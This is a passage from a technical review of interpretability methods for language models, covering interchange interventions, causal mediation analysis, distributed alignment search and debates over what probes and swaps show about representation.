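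By their calculation, if each swap had a random effect, the expected number of groups with more than 20 members would be below 10⁻⁸. A more plausible alternative is that BERT ignores the site altogether. All examples with the same relation would then also form a large group, because the causal model predicts no change for swaps among them. The better evidence is that many swaps within the four groups changed BERT's answer as predicted.

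The swaps showed that BERT uses the relation at this site, but only for some words. The largest group makes up less than 4% of the data and includes only 13 of the 69 more specific words. Geiger and his colleagues point out that these results may understate what BERT does. BERT could use different sites for different inputs, a whole vector may be too coarse a unit, and their search could have missed larger groups.

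### A causal model with nested phrases

The 2021 study by Geiger and colleagues used longer sentences, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread", which contradict each other. A program can label such pairs by comparing matching words, then combining the results into relations between phrases and finally between the whole sentences. BERT labeled 88.5% of the test examples correctly, and an LSTM 46.3%. The swaps tested whether BERT computes the same intermediate relations as the program.

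In a simplified example, the base is the pair "some happy baker" and "no baker", which contradict each other. Its first noun phrase, "happy baker", is more specific than its second, "baker". The source is the pair "every happy person" and "some happy baker". Its first noun phrase is more general than its second, and its label is entailment. Swapping the source's relation into the base would make the base resemble "some baker" and "no happy baker", where neither sentence settles whether the other is true. The predicted label is therefore "neutral", which differs from the labels of both unaltered inputs.

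For each network, they took 1,000 examples that it had labeled correctly and ran swaps for all million ordered pairs, one variable and one site at a time. They again looked for the largest group in which every swap matched in both directions, and required it to include at least one pair with a predicted change. The largest group in BERT had 383 members, compared with 7 in the LSTM. It was for the relation between the two object noun phrases, at the fourth layer and the position of the first sentence's object adjective. For the other twelve variables, the largest groups in BERT had between 55 and 214 members.

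These figures are much harder to raise than IIA scores. If failures occurred at random in 10% of the pairs, the largest consistent group among 1,000 examples would have about 70 members. A group of 383 therefore points to a regular pattern. But its size doesn't show how many of its swaps tested the variable, because one predicted change was enough to meet the requirement.

They also compared rival causal models at the same site by removing words from the set the variable depends on, or adding one. The relation between object noun phrases depends on four words, an adjective and a noun in each of the two sentences.

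| Words that determine the variable | Largest consistent group (of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Both object adjectives and both object nouns | 383 |
| The same four words and the first sentence's subject noun | 372 |
| The same four words without the first sentence's object noun | 338 |
| Both object nouns only | 88 |

None of the 20 or so alternatives did better than the original. The comparison gives strong evidence that the adjectives matter, but a difference of 11 examples is weak evidence against a role for the subject noun.

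Probes decoded the relation at nearly all of the same sites, even after correcting for what a probe could memorize, but swaps succeeded at only a few. The swaps also tested whether the later layers combine the relation with the rest of the base sentence as the causal model does.

A network can also give the right answers without following the causal model. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, BERT models trained with extra examples based on such a program did very well on the same task but had very low IIA.

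### Measuring an effect without predicting an answer

In their causal mediation analysis of gender bias, Vig and colleagues used the same swap only to measure the size of an effect, so they needed no causal model that predicts the answer. In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, the continuation "he" has a probability of 3.1% after "The nurse said that" and "she" has 22.4%. After "The man said that", the figures are 31.5% and 2.4%. The log odds of "he" over "she" rise from −2.0 to 2.6, a *total effect* of about 4.6. (Vig and colleagues report ratios of probabilities instead.)

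The *indirect effect* is the change after swapping a component's activations from the "man" run into the "nurse" run. The *direct effect* is the change when the input is "man" but the component keeps its value from the "nurse" run. In the toy network, the total effect of changing number and tense is 12. The indirect effect through a is 8, and the direct effect, with a held at −1, is 4. These add up exactly to the total because the toy network computes a weighted sum. In a real network they need not, although Vig and colleagues found that they approximately did in GPT-2.

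They tested neurons with 17 sentence templates and 169 professions, or 2,873 sentences. They also tested attention heads, the components that determine which positions a state takes information from, using sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", with "he" replacing "she" in the source input. In the small version of GPT-2, swapping 10 of the 144 heads had as large an effect as swapping all of them. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, partly canceling the contributions of the rest.

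### Finding an input for every value

Unlike a probe edit, a swap can use only states that some input produces. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) includes this limit in its definition of interchange interventions, which set variables only to values that arise in the model. These interventions can combine values from several source inputs in new ways, but each value must still come from some input.

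The runs can also take a long time. In the 2021 study, Geiger and colleagues needed 154 sets of swaps, one for each combination of variable and layer, and each set took an average of 1.15 hours. Much of this time went to testing all ordered pairs, which their search for consistent groups required. IIA is a proportion, so a random sample of pairs is enough to estimate it.

The larger limitation is the narrow range of inputs. Most experimenters write sentences from templates, which make it easy to change one property and keep the words aligned. Geiger and colleagues even padded their sentences with empty tokens so that each grammatical role always had the same position. Results from such sentences may not hold for ordinary text.

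Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, made pairs from existing Spanish sentences. Their program changes the gender or number of a noun and uses the sentence's grammatical structure to find the other words that must agree with it. "El programador talentoso escribió el código" (the talented programmer wrote the code) becomes "La programadora talentosa escribió el código". The second "el" stays the same because it belongs to "código". A native speaker checked 100 of the new sentences and judged 73 of them correct, so an experimenter would have to filter the sentences before using them as source inputs.

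A second input can't supply every value. "Puente" (bridge) is always masculine, so no input supplies a feminine version, and Amini and colleagues limited their gender experiments to nouns for people and animals. Even a grammatical result can be odd, as when changing "mujer" (woman) to "hombre" (man) produces a sentence about a man giving birth to six babies.

They compared the states of the original and altered sentences but did not swap them, so their results don't show what a network uses. The results do show that the choice of sentences matters. The average difference between masculine and feminine states in BERT was similar for two collections of natural text but quite different for template sentences. This may be partly because the templates were machine translations of English sentences about professions, with "handsome" or "pretty" added to force the gender. Probes' accuracy in predicting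 gender also fell, from above 90% on the original sentences to around 60% when the data included the altered ones, which suggests that the probes had relied on other words that tend to occur with one gender.

To use such pairs for swaps, the experimenter would also have to match sites by word, since the same position number can refer to different words in the two runs. In Spanish, for example, "a la programadora" (to the female programmer) becomes "al programador", which is one word shorter, so every later word moves one position earlier.

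## Learning which part of the state to swap

Swapping a whole state copies everything that the site encodes, so in the network with states (a, b, c) it changed tense along with number. Swapping only the part that carries number would leave tense alone, but in a real network nobody knows in advance which part that is. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns which part to swap from the results of the swaps.

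### A swap along one direction

The simplest partial swap changes the state along a single direction d, a vector of length 1. The experimenter measures how far each state extends along d and adds the difference to the base state:

h′ = h_base + (d·h_source − d·h_base)d

In the two-number network, the base state is (−1, −2) and the source state is (1, 2). Along d = (1, 0), the two states have components −1 and 1, so the swap adds 2 to a and gives (1, −2), with an effect of 8. Along d = (0, 1), they have components −2 and 2, so the swap gives (−1, 2), with an effect of 0.

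In this network, the useful direction happens to be a single activation. Geiger and colleagues give a small example where it isn't. A network decides whether two inputs, x and y, are both 1. It computes two activations, h₁ = 0.94x − 0.34y and h₂ = 0.34x + 0.94y, and answers "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. To test whether h₁ carries x, we can use (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. If it does, copying h₁ from the source into the base should have the same effect as changing x from 0 to 1, and the network should answer "true". But the sum after copying is only 1.54, so the network answers "false".

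The network represents x separately, but along the direction (0.94, 0.34), which combines both activations. A swap along that direction gives a sum of 1.88 and the answer "true". An experimenter who tested only individual activations would have wrongly rejected a correct causal model.

### Training the rotation

DAS searches for such directions by gradient descent:

1. Choose a causal model, one of its variables and a site, as for any interchange intervention. Also choose k, the number of directions to swap.
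2. Start with a random orthogonal matrix R. Multiplying a state by R describes the same vector in new coordinates and leaves all lengths and angles unchanged.
3. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and multiply both states by R.
4. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base state with those of the rotated source state. Rotate the result back with the inverse of R and let the base run continue.
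5. Compute the loss, which is −ln p′(y). Here y is the answer that the causal model predicts after the swap, and p′ is the network's prediction.
6. Adjust R by gradient descent to lower the loss. The network's weights stay frozen, so training changes only the choice of directions.
7. After training on many pairs, fix R and measure IIA on pairs that were not in the training data.

If r₁ to rₖ are the first k rows of R, the altered state is

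h′ = h_base + (r₁·h_source − r₁·h_base)r₁ + … + (rₖ·h_source − rₖ·h_base)rₖ

With k = 1, this is the one-direction formula. If k equals the number of activations in the state, it swaps the whole state, and R makes no difference. To test two variables at once, the experimenter gives each its own block of coordinates and can take their values from two source inputs.

The learned direction depends heavily on the training pairs. With only the two sentences from the toy network, half of all directions in the plane would give an IIA of 100%. Gradient descent would not settle on (1, 0), because some other directions have a larger effect than swapping the whole state. If the training data also includes inputs with the states (−1, 2) and (1, −2), where b no longer matches the subject's number, a direction that mixes in too much of b gives wrong answers for some pairs. Only directions within about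 13 degrees of (1, 0) still give the right answer for every pair.

### Where DAS stands between a probe and a swap

Like a probe, DAS learns directions from supervision. The experimenter must know the property's value for every training input, because the causal model needs it to predict the answer. DAS is also an interchange intervention, because the values it writes into the base state come from a real run on a source input.

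A probe's loss doesn't depend on the later layers, whereas the loss in DAS is computed from the network's output after the swap, so its gradient passes through those layers before it reaches R. The figures below show how much this matters in the toy network. The probe is a logistic probe with weights of length 1, and the DAS swap is from the plural sentence into the singular one.

| Direction | Probe loss | DAS loss |
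|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), which the network uses | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| (0, 1), which it ignores | 0.13 | 4.02 |

The probe does better on the unused activation because the two classes are further apart there. DAS strongly favors the activation that the network uses.

Because DAS is trained on the output, it may find a direction that produces the predicted answer when swapped but has no influence on the output when the network processes ordinary inputs.

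### Two tasks with simple solutions

Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on a task from research on reasoning in animals and children. The input is four objects, and the answer is "true" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, while (A, B, C, C) is false. They trained a three-layer network until it answered perfectly, including on objects it had never seen.

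They compared three causal models. The first computes both equalities and then compares them, the second computes only the left equality before the final step, and the third stores the first object. The table gives IIA for a network with 16 activations per layer and 8 coordinates for each variable. Chance accuracy is about 50%.

| Intermediate variables | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
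| Both equalities | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| Left equality only | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| Identity of the first object | 52% | 53% | 51% |

The result doesn't depend on swapping nearly the whole layer. With 8 coordinates for each of two variables, the two swaps together do cover all of it, but one coordinate per variable gave 88% for both equalities, and two gave 97%.

A search over groups of neurons reached at most 60% for the same causal model. This was a weak baseline because the search only tried blocks of adjacent neurons, which have no special status in a network of this kind. A complete search would have taken an estimated 19 years or so, compared with a little over eight minutes for DAS.

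The other test returned to the inference task from the 2020 study by Geiger, Richardson and Potts, in which two sentences differ in one word and may contain "not". After further training, BERT solved the task perfectly. The experimenters applied DAS to the state at the special token at the start of the input. At layer 9, swapping 256 of the 768 coordinates for the relation between the two words, and another 256 for negation, gave an IIA of 100%. At layer 7 it was 67%, and at layer 11 it was 86%. (For the search over neurons, the paper prints the same nine scores as in the equality task, probably by mistake.)

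A perfect score did not show what the 256 coordinates encode. They might hold the relation itself, for instance that "elm" is more specific than "tree", or they might hold the two words, with later layers computing the relation. Swapping either would produce the same answers. To distinguish these possibilities, Geiger and colleagues froze the learned rotation and trained another one inside the subspace to find a smaller part that carried only the identity of one word. If the subspace held only the relation, no such part should exist.

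They found a smaller part that gave an IIA of 97 to 98% when swapped, so BERT apparently stored the two words there. The same test on the left equality in the other task gave 51%, no better than chance, which suggests that this network had computed the equality and no longer kept the first object in that subspace. A high IIA is therefore stronger evidence of what a variable does in the computation than of what it contains.

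All these scores are the best of three training runs. They also come from the pairs used for training, which makes them weaker evidence than scores on new pairs. Overfitting is less of a worry for the equality task, because it had 640,000 training pairs and the rotation had only 16 or 32 dimensions.

### Boundless DAS and Alpaca

The original version of DAS requires the experimenter to choose k. Trying every value for a state with 1,024 activations would require training 1,024 rotations. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns k as well as the rotation.

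Each coordinate of the rotated state gets a weight m between 0 and 1, and the altered coordinate is (1 − m) times its base value plus m times its source value. For a block that begins at the first coordinate, the weight of coordinate i is essentially

mᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^((i − t)/β))

where t is a learned boundary and β is a temperature. With t = 10 and β = 5, coordinate 5 has a weight of 0.73 and coordinate 15 a weight of 0.27, so small shifts of the boundary change the output smoothly and gradient descent can adjust it. During training, β gradually shrinks. At β = 0.5 the same weights are above 0.999 and below 0.001. For the final evaluation, every weight becomes exactly 0 or 1, and the method is ordinary DAS with a learned k.

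Wu and colleagues applied it to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model trained to follow instructions. The prompt instructed the model to say "yes" only if an item's price was between two amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and then gave a price. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time.

One causal model has a variable for whether the price is above the lower limit. Suppose the base prompt has a price of 2.00 with limits of 3.00 and 8.00, and the source prompt has a price of 7.50 with limits of 1.00 and 6.00. Both answers are "no", because the base price is too low and the source price is too high. Swapping the source's value of the variable into the base should change the base answer to "yes", which neither prompt produces by itself.

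| Variables in the causal model | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Above the lower limit | 90% | about 50% |
| Above the lower limit, below the upper limit | 86% | about 50% |
| Midpoint of the two limits | 70% | about 60% |
| The pair of limits | 72% | about 60% |

The two causal models that check the limits directly did much better than the others. Their IIA slightly exceeded Alpaca's accuracy on the task, which can happen when a swap corrects a wrong answer. Swaps worked especially well around layer 10, at positions shortly after the price. In successful runs, swapping each variable required only 5 to 10% of the state.

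The table shows the best result over many sites and three training runs, so some of these scores may be high by luck. The results for new prompts are more convincing. A rotation trained with limits of 5.49 and 8.49 had an IIA of 94%, and it reached 95% with limits of 2.51 and 5.51 without retraining. When the prompts had irrelevant text before the instruction, or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no", IIA was 83% and the model's accuracy was 84%. The change of answer words clearly mattered only in the last few layers, as one would expect if the model chooses the word after the comparison.

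The low scores for the other two causal models are harder to interpret because Wu and colleagues tested only positions from just before the price to the end of the prompt. The limits appear earlier, and Alpaca could store them there and retrieve them through attention. The experiment is evidence against these variables at the tested sites, but it doesn't rule out that Alpaca represents the limits as a pair elsewhere.

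### Comparison with other ways of choosing features

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that compares DAS with other methods on the same causal models and input pairs. One alternative swaps the whole state, and another learns which individual neurons to swap. Others start with features that an unsupervised method has already produced and learn which of them to swap. One such unsupervised method is the sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that describes each state as a combination of a few features from a very large set.

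One task uses multiple-choice questions, and its causal model first finds the position of the correct option and then the letter at that position. If the source's correct option is third, the swap should make the network answer with the letter of the base's third option. Another task is two-digit addition. With 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source, swapping in the source's carry of 0 should change the answer from 42 to 32. The table gives the average IIA over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

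| Variable and language model | DAS | Selected neurons | Selected autoencoder features | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the correct option, Gemma-2 2B | 77% (93%) | 63% (84%) | 51% (65%) | 44% (77%) |
| Continent of a city, Gemma-2 2B | 75% (85%) | 66% (71%) | 64% (72%) | 48% (62%) |
| Carry, Llama-3.1 8B | 54% (65%) | 47% (58%) | 38% (55%) | 35% (45%) |
| Carry, Gemma-2 2B | 31% (35%) | 33% (43%) | 32% (44%) | 29% (35%) |

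DAS had the best average in most comparisons. Mueller and colleagues find this unsurprising, because DAS is the only method that uses the causal model to construct its directions, while the others select from directions that already exist. Its lead shows that there are better directions than individual neurons, but not that the network uses exactly the ones DAS found.

DAS also did not always outperform swapping the whole state. For the letter of the correct answer, the whole-state swap reached 100% at the best layer in Gemma-2, compared with 97% for DAS. This is expected because, near the output, the state at the last position contains little except the answer.

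Every method did poorly on the carry. Gemma-2's results were no better than chance, perhaps because it splits numbers into single digits. Mueller and colleagues consider two explanations. The models may add numbers without a carry variable, or they may encode the carry in a form that no set of fixed directions can isolate. Testing the second explanation requires replacing the rotation with a nonlinear map, but nonlinear maps have a serious problem.

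### A flexible enough map fits any algorithm

The formal definition of a match between a network and a causal model allows any invertible map, not just a rotation. The experimenter uses the map to convert a state into new coordinates, swaps some of them and converts the result back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this definition is trivial without further restrictions, because for any network and any algorithm that satisfy five assumptions, some map gives perfect agreement on every swap.

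Their assumptions are fairly mild:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite strings of text can.
- Different inputs always produce different states in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has at least one state that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to arrange the algorithm's variables in the right order across its layers.
- The network solves the task.

Because each state identifies its input, a map can look up what the algorithm would compute for that input and store it in the new coordinates. After a swap, the map back can look up the algorithm's answer and return a state that makes the network produce it. The network then gives the predicted answer, but the map has carried out the algorithm's computation.

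The two-number network shows how a map can do this. We can describe each state by u = a − b/2 and v = b. Both sentences have u = 0, so they differ only in v. Swapping v changes it from −2 to 2. Since a = u + v/2, converting back gives the state (1, 2), and the log odds rise by 8. The experimenter appears to have swapped only b, which the network ignores, but converting back also changes a from −1 to 1.

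This conversion is linear but not orthogonal. A rotation cannot read one direction and write to another, because it changes a state only along the directions whose values it compares. That is a good reason for DAS to require an orthogonal matrix. A nonlinear map has far more freedom than this linear one, since it can write something different for every input.

Sutter and colleagues then tested whether training can find such maps by repeating the equality task with rotations and with reversible neural networks as maps. IIA fell sharply by the third layer with rotations, as in the original study, but was close to perfect in every layer with the nonlinear maps. The earlier conclusion that the two equalities are located in the first layer therefore holds only for linear encodings. Even in networks with random weights, the most complex maps reached an IIA above 80%.

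They got more extreme results with Pythia, a family of language models. The task is to predict the next word in text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct word is "Juana". The causal model has one variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. Nonlinear maps gave perfect IIA for untrained models of every size, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. These models cannot do the task, so the theorem, which assumes that the network solves it, does not cover this result.

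Training did not always find a map that worked. When the causal model stored the first object in the equality task, IIA stayed around 50% even with a nonlinear map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map being too small, because the states still seemed to contain the object's identity. In the Pythia experiment, IIA was also low when the test sentences used names absent from training. The map had learned something specific to the training names instead of a general way to read the order of names.

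### How much of the objection applies to rotations

The theorem does not cover DAS with a rotation, because the proof needs a map that can treat every input separately and a rotation applies the same directions to all of them. The Pythia results fit this distinction. As the largest model learned the task, the IIA of linear maps rose roughly as its accuracy did and came close to 100% only at the end of training, while the IIA of an eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect throughout. Sutter and colleagues say this makes the linear view intuitively attractive, but they cannot justify it formally. They also found linear maps whose IIA was higher than the network's accuracy, so a rotation may partly learn the task too.

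A rotation can be quite flexible in a large network. Choosing a k-dimensional subspace of an n-dimensional state involves k(n − k) free parameters. Alpaca's states have 4,096 activations, and its variables took up 5 to 10% of them, so the choice of subspace has roughly 0.8 to 1.5 million free parameters, which is a lot for fitting a yes-or-no task.

Experiments on networks with random weights show when this freedom becomes a problem. Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to untrained networks on the equality task, which has 16 input values. IIA did not rise above chance in small networks, but it did once the layers had many times more than 16 activations. They regard the small-network result as evidence that DAS can't create new behavior out of random structure. The results for the larger networks suggest that it can, because a large enough random network contains some directions that happen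 to produce the desired answers.

Wu and colleagues ran the corresponding test on a randomly initialized model with Alpaca's architecture. IIA ranged from 0 to 69% depending on the position, and always giving the most common answer would have scored 66%. DAS had mostly found directions that made the model output "yes" or "no" without distinguishing between them, and it could equally well find directions that made the model output "dog" or "give". When they changed the prompts as they had for Alpaca, IIA fell to 0%, and it was also 0% in a second random model. In Alpaca, the learned directions had kept working on new prompts.

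Scores on random networks are therefore a useful baseline, but a trained network could have more accidental directions for DAS to find than a random one. Success on new kinds of input is stronger evidence. A control task with arbitrary answers can also measure how much DAS can fit by itself.

A linear map can also fit several rival causal models in the same network. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) used Boundless DAS in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*. In their texts, a technician is called "they", a customer is then called "she", and the model has to choose a pronoun for the technician. It could reuse the technician's pronoun ("they"), repeat the latest pronoun ("she") or follow the stereotype for the job ("he"). DAS found a subspace for each of these mechanisms in all six models they tested with it. In Qwen2.5-7B, all three reached at least 93% on prompts designed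 to isolate one of them.

Trinley and colleagues conclude that the mechanisms exist side by side and compete, but high scores for all three could also mean that DAS adapts easily to whatever it has to predict. To check, they froze each rotation and tested it on the prompts designed for the others. In Gemma-2-9B, the rotation for the latest pronoun scored 99% on its own prompts, while the other two rotations scored 26% and 14% on those prompts. The rotations for the given pronoun and the stereotype tended to succeed and fail on the same prompts, so DAS may have found one subspace twice, with separate training runs making it look like two mechanisms.

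Steele, Wen and Han (2026) used such transfer tests to answer the objection directly in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*. They studied texts such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green," and used DAS to find at most four directions that control which of the two colors a language model gives. They reported only how far the effect exceeded that of random subspaces and what leaks through without a learned subspace. Directions trained on one kind of context, such as beliefs, also controlled the answer in other kinds, including fiction and the past, in models from three families.

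A map that had memorized its training pairs would not transfer. But a direction could still transfer while doing something simpler than the causal model describes, such as making the model choose whichever color it would otherwise have rejected. Steele and colleagues tried to narrow this down by training separate subspaces on two outputs of a sorting task in which an object's color determines who receives it. One subspace changed the color the model reported, and the other changed the recipient it inferred. A general switch between answers would have changed both outputs.

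## Which causal claims each intervention supports

If a subspace swap changes "is" to "are", the swapped direction can influence the verb. The swap does not show whether the network normally uses that direction or whether the direction encodes the subject's number. The table orders five claims roughly from weak to strong, but a stronger claim does not always imply the weaker ones, because a site can affect the output without encoding the property under test.

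| Claim | What can support it | Main assumption | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The property is decodable at the site | A probe that predicts it on new inputs | The probe did not learn the property by itself | Probes do no better than on shuffled labels |
| The site affects the output | A whole-state swap | Part of the base run remains, so the result is not trivial | Swaps in both directions have no effect, even together with swaps at other sites |
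| This direction can move the output | A probe edit or a subspace swap | The effect exceeds that of random directions | No effect at any edit size tried |
| The network uses this direction on real inputs | A subspace swap, or a probe edit sized to match real inputs | Later layers treat the altered state like a real one | Fixing the component at one value changes no outputs, and no other site compensates |
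| The network computes with a variable that behaves as the causal model says | Swaps for which rival causal models predict different outputs | The experimenter chose the site and the directions before seeing these results | Outputs on such pairs differ from the predictions |

### Two interventions, two quantities

Both interventions replace a state, but they measure the effects of different replacements. Let h_b be the state at a site when the network processes base input b, and let Y(b) be the log odds of "are" over "is". The expression do(H := h) means that the experimenter replaces the state at the site with h and leaves the rest of the network as it is. If e(h_b, z′) is the state that a probe edit produces for the target value z′, the edit estimates

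mean over b of [Y(b; do(H := e(h_b, z′))) − Y(b)]

A whole-state swap takes its states from source inputs s whose property has the value z′, and estimates

mean over b and s of [Y(b; do(H := h_s)) − Y(b)]

A subspace swap has the same form, with the partly swapped state from the previous section in place of h_s.

A probe edit measures the effect of a state that the probe labels z′, and the result depends on the probe and the size of the edit. An interchange intervention instead measures the effect of states the network computed for real inputs with the value z′, so its result depends on which inputs the experimenter collected.

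In the two-number network, the log odds are 4a, and the singular sentence has a = −1, so its log odds are −4. If two plural sentences have a = 0.5 and a = 1.5, swapping in their states raises the log odds to 2 and 6. The effects are 6 and 10, which average 8. A probe that reads a also outputs "plural" at a = 3, where the effect is 16, but neither plural sentence produces that state.

An experimenter can write any vector into a network exactly and compute the effect. The uncertainty is about how to describe the change, such as whether writing a = 3 counts as "setting the subject's number to plural". Most of the theoretical disagreements below are about such descriptions.

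### What a probe establishes without an intervention

Decodability is a claim about information. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the method, describes training a probe as estimating the mutual information between states and a property, which is the amount by which knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the property. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses the fact that a probe's expected loss sets a lower bound on this quantity:

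mutual information ≥ entropy of the property − loss of the probe

If half of the subjects are plural, the entropy of grammatical number is 1 bit. A probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits then shows that the states carry at least 0.8 bits about number. With a loss of 0.9 bits, the lower bound is only 0.1 bits, but the states could still carry the full bit in a form that the probe cannot decode. The first linear probes on Othello-GPT failed for this reason.

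### What a whole-state swap leaves unnamed

If swapping the whole state at a site changes the output as expected, the result shows mediation: some difference between the two inputs reaches the output through that site. The swap doesn't identify which variable carries the difference. With "author" and "authors", the site might hold the subject's number, the identity of the word, or a choice of verb that the network has already made. In all three cases, the swap would turn "is" into "are". To separate them, the experimenter needs other pairs, such as one whose source sentence has the subject "dogs", which is plural like "authors" but a different word.

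Harding also points out that a swap counts as setting the property to the source's value only if the source state represents that value correctly and represents everything else as the base state does. A correct output on the source input makes this plausible, but the inputs alone cannot guarantee it.

A site can also be sufficient to change the output without being necessary for it. *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability research (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), warns against calling a set of components "the mechanism" just because a swap there changes the behavior, since other components might produce the same behavior without them.

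Suppose a network stores the subject's grammatical number at two sites, as a₁ and a₂, and its later layers compute log odds equal to 4 × max(a₁, a₂). Both values are −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one. Copying the plural state into the first site of the singular run raises the log odds from −4 to 4. Copying the singular state into the first site of the plural run leaves them at 4, because the second site still holds a 1. The first swap alone would suggest that the network uses the first site, while the second alone would suggest that it doesn't. For this reason, Joshi and colleagues endorse testing both whether a component can restore a behavior and whether disrupting it removes the behavior.

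### From moving the output to normal use

A positive probe edit shows that a direction can drive the output. It doesn't show that the direction normally does so, because the edit can trigger a response that real inputs never trigger. Suppose the later layers of the two-number network compute

log odds = 4a + 2 × max(0, b − 3)

In the original pair of sentences, b is −2 for the singular subject and 2 for the plural one, so the second term is zero for both. A probe that reads b still sorts the sentences correctly. An edit toward "plural" with AlterRep's scaling factor of 4 changes b from −2 to 8, which raises the log odds from −4 to 6. This edit changes the verb as expected, even though b contributes nothing when the network processes either real sentence. An interchange intervention that swaps in the plural sentence's value, b = 2, does not change the log odds.

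Evidence that the network normally uses the direction therefore has to come from changes that stay within the range of real values, preferably both increases and decreases. Even then, the experimenter combines one component from the source with the rest of the base state, and this combination might not occur on any input. The claim that the network uses the direction assumes that the later layers respond to this mixture as they would to a real state.

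Null results are ambiguous for both methods. With a probe edit, the probe may have missed the right direction or the edit may have been too small. A whole-state swap has neither problem, so its null result rules out more. But the swap can still leave the output unchanged because another site holds a copy of the information, as with the maximum above, or because the inputs differ in two properties whose effects cancel.

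### Harding's conditions for representation

Harding sets a standard for saying that a network represents a property, drawing on the philosophy of cognitive science. There are three conditions:

- **Information:** the states carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the network uses this information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** a state can, at least in principle, misrepresent the property of its input.

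She treats these as important parts of a theory of representation and not as a complete definition.

To test whether a network uses a property, the experimenter edits the network's state so that probes for that property become less certain while probes for other properties keep nearly the same outputs. If the network then performs worse, it was using the information. The edit has to reduce the certainty of every accurate probe that could plausibly read the state the way the later layers do. Missing one of these probes can produce a false negative, and disturbing another property can produce a false positive.

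In the original two-number network, such an edit has to affect both the a probe and the b probe, so it must change a, which changes the log odds. The test correctly shows that the network uses number information at this site, whereas an edit through the b probe alone detects no such use. However, this result supports only a claim about the whole state and doesn't show which direction the later layers use.

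No experiment can check every suitable probe or every other property, so Harding proposes training several probes as a sample, controlling for properties that appear in plausible rival explanations, and comparing the edit with random edits of the same size. Representation then becomes a matter of degree, which she considers an advantage. By her standard, the repeated deletion that Elazar and colleagues used is only approximate. It covers only linear probes, and it makes their predictions completely uncertain when a smaller reduction in certainty would be enough and might cause less disturbance.

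The misrepresentation condition is meant to explain errors. In Harding's example, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher edits the state toward "noun" and checks whether BERT becomes more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical. The edits by Giulianelli and colleagues, which shifted an LSTM's state toward the correct grammatical number, are an early approximation of such a test. A swap fits the question less well because it inserts the state from another sentence, which may differ from a correct representation of this one.

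*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts nearly the same information condition and a closely related version of use, but rejects misrepresentation as a requirement. Harding includes it because representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. The later paper argues that neither explains anything on its own, so misrepresentation isn't needed to diagnose whether something is a representation. The objection has some merit, since a network could encode the wrong grammatical number for a subject and still choose the right verb through another path. The dispute matters to experimenters mainly when they want to explain mistakes, and it doesn't change how they test for use.

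### Causal abstraction as a standard of explanation

Showing that a network uses information doesn't show what it computes with that information. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers already know every low-level causal fact about a network, because they have its weights and functions, but that these facts don't provide an explanation people can understand. Researchers therefore need a simpler algorithm and a criterion for deciding whether it is faithful to the network.

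Their criterion is that changing a variable in the algorithm should have the same result as changing the corresponding part of the network and translating the outcome into the algorithm's terms. In the two-number network, one can translate negative values of a as "singular" and positive values as "plural". Setting NUMBER to plural makes the causal model output "are", and moving a above zero makes "are" the more probable verb in the network. The translation simplifies the network by leaving out b and treating a = 0.5 and a = 1.5 as the same value, but it still predicts which verb is more probable.

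An ordinary intervention replaces a variable's value or the function that computes it. Geiger and colleagues had to extend this definition to cover swaps along directions. Directions such as (0.94, 0.34) and (−0.34, 0.94) share the same two activations, so replacing either activation changes the components along both directions. Geiger and colleagues define interventions that modify the existing function instead of replacing it, and they show that some classes of these behave like ordinary interventions after a change of coordinates. This justifies describing a swap in DAS as an intervention on a single variable.

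Interchange interventions set a stricter standard than Harding's use condition, which requires only that performance gets worse. A causal model must predict the exact output after each intervention, and interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures how often it does. Harding considers the two approaches compatible and suggests using probes, which take little compute, to help find causal models to test.

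Geiger and colleagues argue that claims about a network's structure can meet the highest standard of falsification because networks, unlike brains or economies, allow perfect measurement and manipulation of their smallest parts. Experimenters can measure and change individual activations perfectly, but whether they can do the same for a variable such as NUMBER depends on how they determine that they have changed it.

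### The risk of circularity

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates the problem with a dialogue. Omar has measured two correlated quantities, A and B. Sofia is certain that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will not affect A. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5, but A also changes. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A too. Omar tries other actions until B is 5 and A has its original distribution, and Sofia declares her prediction confirmed.

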